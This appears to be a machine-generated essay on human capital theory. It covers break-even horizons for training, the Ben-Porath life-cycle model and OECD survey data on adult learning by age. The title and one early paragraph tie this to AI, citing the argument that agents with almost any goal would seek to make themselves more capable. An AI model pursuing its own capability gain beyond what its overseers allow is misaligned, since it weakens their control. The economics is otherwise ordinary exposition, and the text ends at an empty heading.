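# Why people invest less in learning as their remaining horizon shortens, and whether AI agents would do the same

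## Learning as an investment that needs time to pay

Economists use the term human capital for skills and knowledge that raise what a person can produce or earn, and that nobody can sell separately from the person who has them. People acquire much of it early in life, through full-time education and their first jobs, and take on less new training as they age. Economists explain this pattern partly by how long a person has left to use a new skill. A skill acquired at 25 can raise earnings for about forty years, while the same skill acquired at 58 can raise them for perhaps seven, even though a year spent learning it costs a year's pay at either age.

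People may also invest less in learning as they age because they learn more slowly, enjoy study less or have heavier family duties. Researchers have had trouble separating these causes from the effect of having less time left to benefit.

According to a well-known argument in AI research, agents with almost any goal would try to make themselves more capable, because greater capability helps with most goals. But if self-improvement is an investment, an agent's reasons to improve itself depend on how long it can use the result.

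### What learning costs and when it pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the general theory in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which treated schooling, on-the-job training, medical care and even vitamins as ways of putting resources into people to raise their future real income. Here, human capital investment means only the time, effort or money that someone spends now to have more human capital later.

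The largest cost of learning is usually forgone earnings, meaning what the learner would have earned in the time spent learning, rather than fees and books. Jacob Mincer's *On-the-Job Training* (1962) cites calculations that forgone earnings made up more than half of the total cost of schooling in the United States and about 75 per cent of the part that students bore themselves. Trainees at work also forgo earnings when they accept a lower wage at first for a job that will teach them something.

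The returns on learning come later, and people generally value later benefits less than immediate ones. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that value falls. At 5 per cent, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38 today. Skills also lose value over time because people forget them or technology makes them obsolete. Economists call this depreciation.

The remaining horizon is the time a person has left to collect the returns on an investment. For a worker investing in skills, it is the number of years until retirement. It matters more for skills than for machines because skills cannot be sold, so they stop earning when their owner stops work. A farmer of 63 who plans to retire at 65 can still sensibly buy a tractor that will run for twenty years, since a buyer will pay for the eighteen that are left, but she cannot resell a diploma. Becker noted that human capital "cannot be sold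 and is rather poor collateral on loans", and concluded that investors would want a higher return from it to compensate.

### A one-year course at three ages

Suppose that a worker can leave work for c years of full-time learning and will then earn more by a share a until retirement, which is H years away at the start. Tuition is free, and pay would otherwise stay level. A worker who skips the course collects H years of pay at the old rate. A worker who takes it collects H − c years at 1 + a times that rate. The two totals are equal when

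H = c(1 + a)/a.

This is the break-even horizon, the shortest remaining horizon at which the investment repays its cost. For a one-year course that adds 10 per cent to earnings, it is 11 years, because the course takes one year and the higher earnings take another ten to make up for the lost pay. The level of pay doesn't affect the result, because a high earner loses more during the course but gains proportionally more after it.

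Discounting lengthens the wait, since the cost comes first and the gains come last. With a discount rate r, applied continuously, the break-even horizon becomes

H = −(1/r) × ln[((1 + a)e^(−rc) − 1)/a].

At a rate of 5 per cent, the same course takes about 15.4 years to repay its cost. At rates above roughly 9.5 per cent, it never does, however long the worker stays in the labour force.

The table gives the result for three workers who retire at 65 and learn equally well. The unit is one year of the worker's current pay.

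| Age at start | Remaining horizon | Net gain without discounting | Net gain at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 years | +2.9 | +0.66 |
| 45 | 20 years | +0.9 | +0.19 |
| 58 | 7 years | −0.4 | −0.48 |

The 25-year-old should take the course, and would still gain if tuition were half a year's pay. The decision is close for the 45-year-old, because the discounted gain is about ten weeks' pay and a modest fee would cancel it. The 58-year-old loses with or without discounting. The last age at which the course breaks even is 54 without discounting, and between 49 and 50 at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

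By this arithmetic, a short horizon rules out only learning that takes a long time relative to the gain it brings. A one-week course that adds 1 per cent to pay breaks even in just under two years, so it would still suit the 58-year-old well.

Depreciation can matter as much as the discount rate. If the 10 per cent gain fades by 5 per cent a year, the break-even horizon without discounting rises from 11 years to nearly 15. With 5 per cent depreciation and a 5 per cent discount rate, the course does not repay its cost at any age.

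The example also depends on a fixed retirement date. If the 58-year-old responds to the course by working until 66, she still has seven paid years, all at the higher rate, and she comes out ahead even at a 5 per cent discount rate, ignoring the value to her of the lost year of retirement. Mincer (1974), in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, worked out this case for schooling. If people who study longer delay retirement by the same amount, the extra pay needed to compensate them does not depend on the length of working life. He thought this assumption was closer to the facts than a fixed retirement date. In the American survey data he used, men with eight years of schooling retired on average at 65 after working for 47 years, and men with seventeen or more retired at 70 after working for 45. The horizon argument is therefore strongest when something outside the worker's control, such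 as health or a compulsory retirement age, sets the retirement date.

### Mincer and Becker before 1967

In *Investment in Human Capital and Personal Income Distribution*, Mincer (1958) studied inequality by modeling a population with identical abilities and free entry to every occupation. Occupations differ only in the training they require, and each year of training takes a year off working life. People will enter an occupation with long training only if it pays enough to make up for the delay, so lifetime earnings, discounted to the moment of choice, must be equal across occupations. The resulting ratio of trained to untrained workers' annual pay is always above one. It rises with the discount rate, and it is larger when working life is shorter, because workers have fewer years to recover the cost of training.

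This reverses the break-even calculation by taking the horizon as given and finding how much a course must raise pay. Without discounting, one year of training must raise pay by about 2.6 per cent for someone with forty years left, 5.3 per cent for someone with twenty and 16.7 per cent for someone with seven. Mincer was comparing occupations and did not apply the result to people of different ages.

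In a 1962 article, Becker observed that young people are more likely than older ones to be in school, to train at work, to change jobs and to move. He treated all of these as investments and argued that the young have more reason to make them "because they can collect the return over more years". He added that this incentive would exist even if age had no effect on ability, responsibilities or attitudes. He extended the point to people whose time in an activity is short for reasons other than age. Tourists have less reason than residents to learn where to shop, and conscripts have less reason than professional soldiers to acquire purely military skills.

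Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, a book chapter that reworked the article, showed how to correct for a finite life. At interest rate r, a steady return that lasts n years is worth a fraction 1 − (1 + r)^(−n) of the same return for ever. At 5 per cent, that fraction is 86 per cent for forty years, 62 per cent for twenty and 29 per cent for seven. The value of an investment in learning therefore falls slowly as the early years of a career pass, and faster in the later years. Becker found that the return on an American college education would rise only slightly if graduates never left the labour force, and said that the effect was stronger for investments made after about age forty. A footnote applies the idea to working elephants, citing a children's book in which ten years of training, costing nearly $5,000, seemed reasonable for an animal that usually lives past sixty.

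Mincer's 1962 paper supplied the first estimates of how much workers invest in training on the job. Few firms kept usable records of training costs, so he inferred the costs from census incomes. He compared the earnings of men at successive levels of schooling, year by year. When men earned less than their earlier training should have brought them, he counted the difference as investment. He estimated that a male college graduate in 1958 could expect to invest about $31,000 in training on the job over his life, compared with $26,000 in schooling. The yearly investment in training on the job fell after men entered the labour force and was negligible by about the age of forty. Mincer said this was consistent with theory, because younger people have longer to collect the returns.

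The age pattern is weaker evidence for the effect of a shorter horizon than it appears, because the method infers investment from the shape of the earnings curve. If the curve levels off towards forty, the method will show little investment at forty, whatever caused the levelling. Mincer (1989), in *Job Training*, later calculated training costs directly from wages and the time workers spent in training. For 1976, this gave between 65 and 80 per cent of the earnings-based figure, which supports the rough size of the total but does not show that a shorter horizon caused the decline.

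### Other reasons for learning less with age

Becker listed rival explanations for why the young invest more in learning: they may be more interested in it, more able to absorb new ideas, less tied down by family, more easily supported by parents, or more willing to change their routine. In 1962 he wrote only that these might not be the "entire explanation", but by 1964 he had changed this to "main explanation". The economist Yoram Ben-Porath went further in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967), the paper that gave the theory its standard mathematical form. On its first page, he called the longer period of returns the main reason why mostly the young invest. In all three passages the argument is theoretical, with no comparison of people who differ only in their remaining horizon.

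Becker proposed telling the explanations apart by comparing skills that stay useful for decades with skills that quickly become obsolete. If a skill raises earnings for only two years, a worker of 30 and a worker of 60 who will retire at 65 get the same return from it, so the younger worker's longer horizon gives no advantage. If the horizon explains why older workers learn less, the gap in learning between young and old should therefore be small for short-lived skills and large for durable ones. Becker supposed that slower learning or heavier family duties would instead reduce both kinds of learning alike. The test is weaker if durable skills are also harder to learn, because a decline in learning ability would then produce the same pattern as a shorter horizon.

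Economic theory alone gives reasons to invest in learning early besides the shortening horizon. Mincer's 1974 summary of the theory lists two, and neither requires a working life that ends.

Delay by itself makes an investment less valuable. Becker gave the example of a $100 outlay that yields $10 a year forever, when other investments pay 5 per cent. For an 18-year-old who invests at once, the gain is worth $100. If she waits five years, it is worth about $78, valued at age 18. (For a ten-year wait Becker gave a figure under $50, but his assumptions yield about $61.) The returns never end in this example, so her remaining horizon doesn't affect the result, yet she still does best to invest immediately.

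Forgone earnings also tend to rise with age, because each round of learning makes a person's time more valuable and the next round more expensive. This effect cancels out in the one-year course, where the gain was a percentage of pay and grew along with the cost. But when a skill brings a fixed sum, such as a licence worth $3,000 a year to anyone who holds it, an older and better-paid worker gives up more for the same reward. Mincer allowed for an exception. If experience makes people better at learning as fast as it makes them better at earning, they learn more in each hour of study as that hour becomes more expensive, so the cost of acquiring a given amount of skill need not rise.

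## The Ben-Porath model: how a finite working life sets the amount of learning

Ben-Porath's 1967 model assumes that learning ability keeps pace with earning power, which Mincer treated as an exception. The cost of acquiring skill therefore stays the same throughout a career, so once full-time education is over, only the approach of retirement makes a person learn less. A person in the model also decides at each moment how to divide her time between learning and earning, rather than whether to take an all-or-nothing course.

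### Producing skill

Let K be a person's stock of human capital, counted in standard units that each bring in a₀ a year on the labour market. If she spends all her time working, she earns a₀K, which is her earning capacity. If she gives a fraction s of her time to learning and buys a quantity D of other inputs, such as tuition and books, she produces new skill at the yearly rate

Q = b₀ × (sK)^(b₁) × D^(b₂).

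The constant b₀ measures how productive her learning is. The exponents b₁ and b₂ are positive and add up to less than one, so learning has diminishing returns. If they add up to 0.5, she has to put in four times as much time and money to learn twice as much in a year. She therefore gains by spreading her learning over many years instead of cramming.

Skill depreciates at a yearly rate d, so her stock changes by Q − dK a year. Learning costs her

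I = a₀sK + mD,

where a₀sK is forgone earnings and m is the price of the purchased inputs. She tries to maximise the discounted value of whatever earning capacity remains after these costs, from the present date t until retirement at date T:

∫ₜᵀ e^(−r(v−t)) × [a₀K(v) − I(v)] dv,

where r is the discount rate. Ben-Porath assumed that she knows T for certain, can borrow and lend freely at the rate r, and has a fixed number of hours to divide between work and learning. He also left out any pleasure she might take in studying or in knowing things. How much to learn is then purely a question of money.

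### Why learning declines towards retirement

One more unit of skill adds a₀ a year to her earning capacity at first, and less each year as it depreciates. Discounting reduces the value of the later returns further. Adding up everything the unit brings in until retirement gives its value at date t:

P(t) = (a₀/(r + d)) × [1 − e^(−(r+d)(T−t))].

This value reaches zero at T. It does not depend on how much skill she already has or how much she is learning that year.

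The cost is easiest to see when learning takes only time and the exponent is 0.5. To produce Q units of skill in a year, she must then divert (Q/b₀)² units of her human capital from paid work, at a cost of a₀(Q/b₀)². One more unit costs 2a₀Q/b₀². This marginal cost starts at zero and rises in proportion to Q, and her existing stock of skill does not enter into it. She should keep adding to her learning until the next unit would cost as much as it is worth, so that

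Q = (b₀²/2) × P(t)/a₀.

As she gets older, P falls but the cost line doesn't move, so she learns a little less each year and nothing at T. If learning takes only her time, a general rise in pay doesn't change how much she learns, because it raises the cost of an hour's study and the reward for it equally. If learning also takes purchased inputs such as tuition, higher pay leads her to learn more, because those inputs then cost less relative to the return.

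If working life never ended, P would stay at a₀/(r + d) forever. The benefit and cost of producing new skill would then stay the same, so she would produce the same amount every year. Her stock of skill would grow until depreciation cancelled each year's learning.

Even then, she would spend a falling share of her time learning as long as her stock of skills was growing, because a more skilled person needs fewer hours to produce the same amount of new skill. García and Heckman (2023) solve this case without depreciation in their lecture notes, *Human Capital Accumulation and Earnings Dynamics over the Life Cycle*. Under their formula, with a 5 per cent discount rate and an exponent of 0.5, the share of time spent learning is one half ten years after full-time education ends and one quarter after thirty years. A falling share of training time is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that people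 are responding to a shorter horizon.

### Small effects early and large effects late

The table shows P/a₀, the value of a unit of skill measured in years of its initial return, when the discount rate and depreciation add to 7 per cent. The other columns show a person's yearly production of new skill relative to that of someone with forty years left. These ratios depend on the sum of the exponents, b = b₁ + b₂, because production of new skill is proportional to (P/a₀)^(b/(1−b)). The three values of b roughly span the later estimates.

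| Years left | P/a₀ | New skill per year, b = 0.35 | New skill per year, b = 0.5 | New skill per year, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10.8 | 89% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 71% | 54% | 8% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 54% | 31% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 24% | 7% | under 0.01% |

With an endless horizon P/a₀ would be 14.3, and a unit of skill is already worth 94 per cent of that to a person with forty years left. If she waits a year to learn it, its value to her falls by about half a per cent. For a person with five years left, the same delay lowers the value by 17 per cent. A higher discount rate or faster depreciation makes the early part of the curve even flatter. If the two rates add up to 15 per cent, the value of a unit falls by less than 5 per cent between forty and twenty years before retirement.

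A change in the retirement age should therefore affect older people much more than younger ones. At 7 per cent, raising it from 65 to 67 makes a unit of skill worth about 31 per cent more to a person of 60, 4 per cent more to a person of 45 and 1 per cent more to a person of 30. Researchers can check this by studying reforms that raise pension ages.

A given fall in P reduces learning more when b is higher, because marginal cost then rises less steeply with the speed of learning. When b is close to one, marginal cost is almost flat, so even a modest fall in P leads to a large cut in learning. Between forty and twenty years before retirement, yearly output of new skill falls by 20 per cent if b = 0.5 and by about 59 per cent if b = 0.8. Spending on learning, including forgone earnings, falls faster, by 36 and 67 per cent respectively, because people give up the most expensive units of skill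 first.

If b equals one, a person either studies full-time or not at all. García and Heckman solve a version of this case in which a person studies full-time until a fixed number of years before retirement and then stops for good, so each year added to working life adds a whole year of study. Ben-Porath thought this unrealistic for an individual, since pay would jump once and then never rise. But he showed that if people stop studying at different ages, their average earnings can still follow a smooth curve. The rise in average pay with age therefore does not prove that each person faces diminishing returns.

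### From full-time study to peak earnings

A young person may want to learn more than she can. Skill is valuable to her because she has decades left to work, but her stock of it is small, so even if she spends all her time learning, she produces less than the amount at which marginal cost would equal P. She therefore studies full-time and earns nothing. Her yearly output of skill can rise during this period, because a larger stock makes each hour of study and each purchase of teaching or books more productive. A unit of skill is also worth more than P at this stage, because it makes the rest of her education cheaper as well as raising her later pay.

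Full-time study ends when her stock of skill is large enough that producing the new skill she wants no longer takes all her time. People who start with more earning power reach that point sooner, while people who learn more productively study full-time for longer. In one of García and Heckman's numerical examples, with an endless horizon, full-time learning lasts about 24 years at a discount rate of 4 per cent, 19 years at 5 per cent and 16 years at 6 per cent.

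She then combines work and learning for the rest of her career. In the basic model, she stops learning only at the moment she retires, because the marginal cost of learning starts at zero and a small enough amount is worthwhile at any time before then. If even the first unit cost five times its initial annual return, she would stop about six years before retirement at the 7 per cent rate used in the table.

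The economist Lester Thurow raised a related objection in a comment on *The Production of Human Capital over Time* (Ben-Porath, 1970), a follow-up paper that tested the model. He pointed out that major investments in skill come in lumps. For example, a person has to learn most of an electrician's trade before she can work as one. For such skills, the break-even horizon describes late-career decisions better than a smooth decline in learning does.

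The model also separates what people could earn from what they do earn. Observed earnings are earning capacity minus the earnings forgone while learning. Early in a career they are well below capacity, and they rise quickly both because skill is accumulating and because less time goes into learning. Capacity peaks when each year's new skill just replaces what depreciation removes. Observed earnings peak later, because the worker is still moving time from learning into paid work when capacity peaks.

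Suppose a person finishes full-time study at 25 and retires at 65, with b = 0.5, no purchased inputs, a 4 per cent discount rate and 3 per cent depreciation. Her earning capacity peaks at about 54, but her pay keeps rising until shortly before 60. Without depreciation, neither would fall before retirement. So a shorter horizon alone slows the growth of earnings but doesn't reverse it. Pay falls late in a career because skills depreciate and replacing them is no longer worth the cost.

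### Whether skill makes learning cheaper

The cost of learning stays steady because the model assumes neutrality, meaning that skill raises the value of an hour of study in the same proportion as it raises the value of an hour of work. The term sK expresses this assumption.

Ben-Porath's 1967 paper already sketched the alternative. Give the share of time and the stock of skill separate exponents, g₁ and g₂:

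Q = b₀ × s^(g₁) × K^(g₂) × D^(b₂).

If g₁ is larger than g₂, skill raises pay more than it helps with further learning, so learning declines faster than it would from the shortening horizon alone. If g₂ is larger, learning costs skilled people less, and they may learn more for part of their career before learning falls as retirement approaches.

In 1970, Ben-Porath tested neutrality against Mincer's estimates of how much American men invested in on-the-job training in 1958. If neutrality holds and skills do not depreciate, the percentage by which spending on learning falls each year should grow at a rate close to the discount rate, whatever the value of b. Mincer's estimates implied discount rates in the high twenties for men with elementary schooling, the low twenties for high-school graduates and the high teens for college graduates. These were well above the rates of return in Mincer's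 own data, which were 19.3, 15.1 and 11.5 per cent. Investment also fell too sharply after the men reached their mid-thirties and stopped in their mid-forties. Ben-Porath therefore tentatively rejected neutrality.

Mincer, commenting on the paper, thought the problem was more basic. Using the rates of return in his data, he calculated the model's implied decline in investment with b = 0.95 and retirement at 65. The calculation implied that investment by men without a college education would stay almost level for the first half of their careers. It also implied that net investment by men with elementary schooling would end at 59, but in his series it ended at 40. Only a value of b around 0.99 came close to fitting the figures, and if b were exactly 1, people would make all their investments at the very start. He argued that returns several decades away count for so little after discounting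 that the finite length of life is often of secondary importance.

The flatness that Mincer found depends heavily on his discount rates. With forty years left, a man would cut his investment by about 0.2 per cent a year at a discount rate of 19.3 per cent, but by about 9 per cent a year at 7 per cent with the same value of b. Mincer's objection still weakens the claim that the horizon explains why people in their twenties and thirties invest less each year. It is a weaker objection for people in their late fifties, because P falls quickly for them at any plausible discount rate. Mincer also suggested that depreciation might speed up in the second half of a career, which would end net investment earlier.

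The economist James Heckman estimated the exponents on time and human capital separately in *Estimates of a Human Capital Production Function Embedded in a Life-Cycle Model* (1976). He used average wages and hours at each age for white, college-educated American men in the 1970 census, and set the interest rate at 10 per cent. In his general model, the exponent was 0.99 on time and −6.69 on human capital. Neutrality requires the two exponents to be equal, and Heckman decisively rejected that hypothesis.

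Taken literally, an exponent of −6.69 means that a person with 10 per cent more human capital gains only about half as much new skill from an hour of study. Heckman doubted that the figure could be so negative, and suggested that the lack of data on purchased inputs might have distorted it. When he used a simpler model, in which existing skill did not affect learning or depreciate, he estimated an exponent on time of 0.67. Investment became negligible by age 37 in the general model and by 47 in the simpler one. If either age were right, people would learn almost nothing in the last two decades of their careers, so a shorter horizon could reduce their learning very little in those years.

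In a comment on Heckman's paper, T. Paul Schultz said he could not be confident that the general model's values were precise or even plausible. The men's hours hardly varied between the ages of 27 and 52, so much of the useful variation came from men in their early twenties, some of whom were probably still finding jobs or studying part-time. Schultz also objected that Heckman took working hours as given when estimating a theory in which people choose them. He thought that without more direct information about training, using post-school investment to explain how wages change with age was close to a tautology.

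Ben-Porath offered a reason to expect skill to become less useful for learning as people age. Young people have a lot of learning ahead of them, so they benefit from acquiring skills that make it easier, while older people benefit more from skills that raise their pay directly. If he is right, the departure from neutrality is partly a response to a shorter horizon, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the rising cost of learning.

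Heckman's theory also changes how the horizon should be measured. If people choose their working hours, the value of skill depends on the discounted hours of work still to come. Someone who plans to work part-time from 55 therefore has less reason to train than a person who plans to work full-time until the same retirement age. People who expect to work longer hours in future may increase their learning for a while as they get older.

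### Hours of work and hidden training

Earning capacity can't be observed directly, so it is hard to test the prediction that it peaks before pay does. Mincer (1994), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Lifecycle of Earnings*, used working hours to look for the gap. According to the standard theory of labour supply, people work most when their time is most valuable. The value of an hour is what a worker could earn by spending all of it on production, so hours should follow capacity and peak before observed wages do. Mincer calculated that the gap should be roughly one divided by the rate of return on training, or about eight years at a return of 12 per cent.

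He used annual surveys of American men from 1964 to 1991 and followed six birth cohorts, the oldest aged 55 at the start and the youngest 30. Hours peaked before wages in every cohort, on average by six to ten years. Comparisons of men of different ages in a single year were less consistent, with gaps ranging from one to sixteen years, and in some cases hours did not peak first.

The gap in the cohort data is close to the predicted size, which is better evidence than finding only that hours start to fall first. It is still open to other readings. The curves are fairly flat near the top, and where the peak was ambiguous, Mincer chose the oldest age. Becker and Gilbert Ghez had earlier found the same ordering and explained it without hidden training, arguing that positive interest rates encourage people to do more of their work early in life. Mincer replied that their explanation did not predict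 how long the gap should be.

Even if training explains the gap, the test cannot show why workers train less as they age. Pay would peak after capacity whether a worker of 55 cut back on learning because retirement was near or because studying had become harder. Economy-wide wage growth also changes when the peaks occur. Mincer estimated that one extra percentage point of growth a year would delay the peak in wages by almost seven years, so the age at which pay peaks does not reliably show when investment stops.

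Mincer also examined the model's implications for differences between people. Those who learn easily face a lower marginal cost of learning at every age, so they should both stay in school longer and train more at work. In American panel data, workers with more schooling did receive more training at the same level of experience, and people who had trained in the 1970s were more likely to train again in 1985, even after changing employer. Comparing training at different ages can therefore mislead if the older workers also had less schooling.

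### Later estimates and late-career learning

Economists still use the model. Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, fitted a version of it to American census data from 1940 to 2020. They show that comparing workers with different amounts of experience in a single year can greatly understate how much wages grow over a career. In 1940, college-educated men with thirty to thirty-nine years of experience earned 63 per cent more than those with less than ten. But college-educated men who entered the labour market around 1940 saw their real wages more than triple over the next thirty years, a period of rapid economic growth.

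Fonseca and colleagues also estimate that recent cohorts started work with less human capital and learned less productively than earlier ones. Data from a single year mix these generational differences with differences in the working time people have left. Mincer's 1958 training estimates and Heckman's census averages both have this problem, and Ben-Porath acknowledged that it might explain part of the early halt in investment.

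Polachek, Das and Thamma-Apiroam (2014), in *Heterogeneity in the Production of Human Capital*, followed the same people over time to avoid comparing different generations. Using a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979, they fitted a separate earnings curve to each of 1,928 men, with 15 to 24 observations per man. The procedure reached a solution for 1,868 of them. The average depreciation rate was 2.7 per cent and the average discount rate 4.1 per cent. Their sum, 6.8 per cent, is close to the 7 per cent in the table.

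The average value of b was 0.35, and individual values ranged from 0.01 to 0.70. Earlier studies that estimated one value for a whole population mostly found between 0.5 and 0.8. In the model, a person with b = 0.35 and ten years left to work still produces 71 per cent as much new skill each year as she did with forty years left, while a person with b = 0.8 produces only 8 per cent as much. Both declines are consistent with the model, so finding that workers in their mid-fifties still learn a good deal would not refute it unless independent evidence showed that b was high.

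Polachek and colleagues report that the gap between potential and actual earnings narrows with age, as it should if people spend less time learning as they get older. Among men who had just started work, the most common actual pay was about $100 a week and the most common potential pay was about $250, in 1982–84 dollars. But they calculated potential earnings from the fitted model, so the narrowing is not independent evidence for the model.

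They also kept the neutrality assumption and assumed that every man expected to retire at 65, so their data could not show whether men with different retirement dates invested differently. None of the men had reached his mid-fifties, so the estimates don't cover the last years before retirement, when a shorter horizon should reduce learning most.

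## How much adults train at each age, and the competing explanations

The Survey of Adult Skills covers people aged 16 to 65, so it includes the last years before retirement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs this household survey about once a decade. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, interviewers in 31 countries and economies tested people's literacy, numeracy and problem-solving and asked about their recent learning.

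Zakrzewska (2025) reports in *Staying in the game* that about a third of people aged 60 to 65 had taken part in education or training in the past year, compared with over half of those aged 25 to 44. Participation fell most sharply between the 55–59 and 60–65 age groups.

### What the survey counts as learning

The size of the decline depends on what counts as learning. The OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* defines formal learning as learning that lasts at least a semester and leads to a recognised qualification, such as a degree. Non-formal learning, which includes courses, workshops and private lessons, is also organised but is shorter or brings no recognised qualification. Informal learning is what people pick up from colleagues or by doing their jobs.

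Zakrzewska's training figures cover formal and non-formal learning for any purpose. The OECD's *Who is missing out?* counts only learning for a current or future job, and finds that 51 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 took part, 43 per cent of those aged 35 to 54 and 26 per cent of those aged 55 to 65. Zakrzewska also uses a weighted average of countries, while the OECD percentages give every OECD country equal weight. The OECD's *Approaching retirement* (2025) repeats the 26 per cent figure but describes it as including informal learning, which the original measure excludes.

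| Measure | Who is included | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or non-formal learning for any purpose, past year | All adults | Over 50% at 25–44 | About 33% at 60–65 |
| Formal or non-formal job-related learning, past year | All adults | 51% at 25–34 | 26% at 55–65 |
| Non-formal courses with employer funding, past year | Employed adults | About 35% at 30–44 | 25% at 60–65 |
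| Learning by doing, at least weekly | Employed adults | 62% at 25–29 | 45% at 60–65 |

Part of the gap arises because some younger adults are still finishing their initial education. The survey counts 26-year-olds completing a first degree together with people who have returned to study after years of work. Only 1 per cent of people aged 60 to 65 were in formal learning.

Older generations also have less schooling and hold different jobs. When Zakrzewska compared workers with the same education and occupation, those aged 55 to 65 were 7 percentage points less likely to train than those aged 25 to 34, and 14 points less likely to learn by doing. After adjusting for education, wages, type of job and other characteristics, the OECD found that the gap in job-related learning between these age groups shrank from about 25 points to between 12 and 14. Some of that reduction probably comes from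 excluding people without a job, who have no wage to compare.

### Differences between countries and since the last round

The differences between countries are larger than the average difference between age groups. According to the OECD, 58 per cent of adults in Finland and Norway took part in job-related learning, but only 13 per cent in Korea. Around half of Norwegians, Finns and Danes aged 55 to 65 took non-formal courses, compared with less than a fifth of people that age in Poland, Korea and the Slovak Republic.

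Zakrzewska found that the age gap in non-formal training tends to be larger where people leave the labour market earlier, especially among women. Korean women left at 67 on average in 2022, and the gap there between women aged 25 to 54 and those aged 55 to 65 was 11 percentage points. In Poland, the Slovak Republic and Austria, women left at 61 or 62, and the older group trained at less than half the rate of the younger one. The horizon explanation predicts this pattern, but Korea is a weak example because few Koreans of any age train, which keeps the gap in percentage points small. In the job-related data for both sexes, Koreans aged 55 to 65 were about a third as likely to train as those aged 25 to 34, one of the largest relative differences in the survey. Causation could also run the other way, since training may help people stay employed longer.

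The average gap in job-related learning between the youngest and oldest groups has narrowed from 30 to 24 percentage points since the previous round, which most countries held in 2012. In Korea it fell from 33 to 14. Longer working lives could have narrowed the gap, but so could a change in the questionnaire. The earlier survey had several detailed questions about different kinds of non-formal training, and the new one has a single question. If that question misses the same proportion of courses at every age, the gap in percentage points shrinks even if nobody behaves differently.

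The same change makes the overall trend uncertain. The OECD reports that participation fell in more countries than it rose, with significant increases only in Ireland and Estonia. But in the European Union's Adult Education Survey, which covers learning for any purpose, participation rose from 40 to 47 per cent over roughly the same decade.

### Most courses are short

Most training is much shorter than the one-year course in the earlier break-even example. Among non-formal job-related activities, 42 per cent last a day or less, 40 per cent last between a day and a week, and only 4 per cent last longer than a month. These figures describe the activity each person considered most important, so they don't show total training time over a year.

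Even a worker with one year left recovers the day's pay she loses by taking a one-day course if it raises her earnings by about 0.4 per cent. A shorter horizon should therefore discourage people from taking a degree or learning a new trade much more than from attending a workshop.

Some courses have little to do with raising pay. Health and safety training, including first aid, accounts for 18 per cent of non-formal job-related activities, and the law often requires it. An employer that has to train everyone on a site must include the 63-year-olds, so this kind of training should fall little with age until people stop working.

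### Comparing the decline with the model

The next table compares the OECD's figures for job-related learning with the Ben-Porath model, in which a unit of skill loses most of its value late in a career. The model columns assume retirement at 65 and discount and depreciation rates that add up to 7 per cent, and they use ages 30, 45 and 60 to represent the three age groups. As before, b measures how strongly learning responds to the value of skill.

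| Age group | Took part in training | Relative to ages 25–34 | New skill in model, b = 0.35 | New skill in model, b = 0.5 | New skill in model, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35–54 | 43% | 84% | 90% | 82% | 46% |
| 55–65 | 26% | 51% | 54% | 32% | 1% |

The survey figures are close to the column for b = 0.35, which is also the average that Polachek and colleagues estimated for American men. But the columns measure different things. The survey counts everyone who took at least one course, so a person who cuts her training from ten days a year to one is still a participant. In the basic model, everyone keeps learning a little until the day they retire, so participation would stay at 100 per cent.

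The survey also includes people who have already stopped work, which makes the decline with age steeper. In the OECD data, 43 per cent of employed adults had trained in the past year, compared with 14 per cent of those neither working nor looking for work. In Zakrzewska's figures, the share of all adults taking employer-funded courses falls by more than half between the ages of 30–44 and 60–65, from about 30 to 14 per cent. Among employed adults it falls by less than a third, from about 35 to 25 per cent.

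So a large part of the steep drop after 60 comes from people leaving work. Retired people have little reason to learn job skills, but under the horizon explanation, people also cut back while they are still working because they expect to stop. The figures for employed adults are a better test of this, though they may understate the effect. Many people still working at 63 probably plan to continue for several years, and those who had only a year or two left at 58 have often stopped working by then.

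The decline also starts later among graduates. Their participation in non-formal learning stays around 60 per cent until age 54 and is still 49 per cent at 60–65. In the population as a whole, participation starts to fall about ten years earlier. Among people who did not finish upper secondary school, it is only 9 per cent by 60–65. The graduate pattern looks more like the model's, with a long flat stretch followed by a fall. Graduates also tend to retire later, which would delay their decline. But in Mincer's American data, the most educated men retired five years later than the least educated, which would account for at most about half of a ten-year delay.

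### Forgone earnings and slower learning

If older people train less because their time has become more expensive, training should fall most in occupations where pay rises most with age. Zakrzewska found that managers aged 55 to 65 earn over 50 per cent more than managers aged 25 to 34, while in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, the difference is only about 5 per cent. Yet graduates, who are more likely to hold jobs in which pay keeps rising, keep training the longest.

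Many trainees also lose no pay while they learn. According to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*, 74 per cent of non-formal job-related courses take place in paid working hours. The employer still loses a day's output, and workers may pay for this through lower wages in the long run. But forgone earnings poorly explain why a worker declines a course that her employer offers on a normal working day.

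Slower learning would also reduce training. If a 60-year-old needs twice as many hours as a 30-year-old to master the same program, she has less reason to take the course, even if both would use the program for the same number of years. If this explanation is right, we should see people of all ages shift towards learning that builds on what they already know, with the largest shift among those whose ability to learn has declined most.

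Test scores fall with age. In the 2023 survey, people aged 60 to 65 scored 12 per cent lower in literacy than those aged 25 to 29. Some of that difference is generational, so Zakrzewska also followed groups born in the same years from one survey to the next. Literacy fell by 9 per cent among people who were 50 to 54 in 2012, and by 5 per cent among those who were 25 to 29. The fall in the younger group suggests that something besides ageing lowered scores over the decade. Hanushek and colleagues tested the same adults in Germany twice and found that literacy peaked at 41 and numeracy at 46.

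These tests measure what people can do rather than how quickly they learn. Zakrzewska notes that evidence of older participants performing worse after training is limited to software courses, and that teaching methods often suit younger workers better. Skills may also fall because people learn less. Over the decade, literacy fell by 9 per cent or more among cleaners, machine operators and building workers, but by 4 per cent or less in some professional and managerial occupations. If people lose skills they don't use, a worker who stops training because retirement is near may score lower a few years later, and an observer could mistake her low score for the reason she stopped.

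### Early skills and obsolete ones

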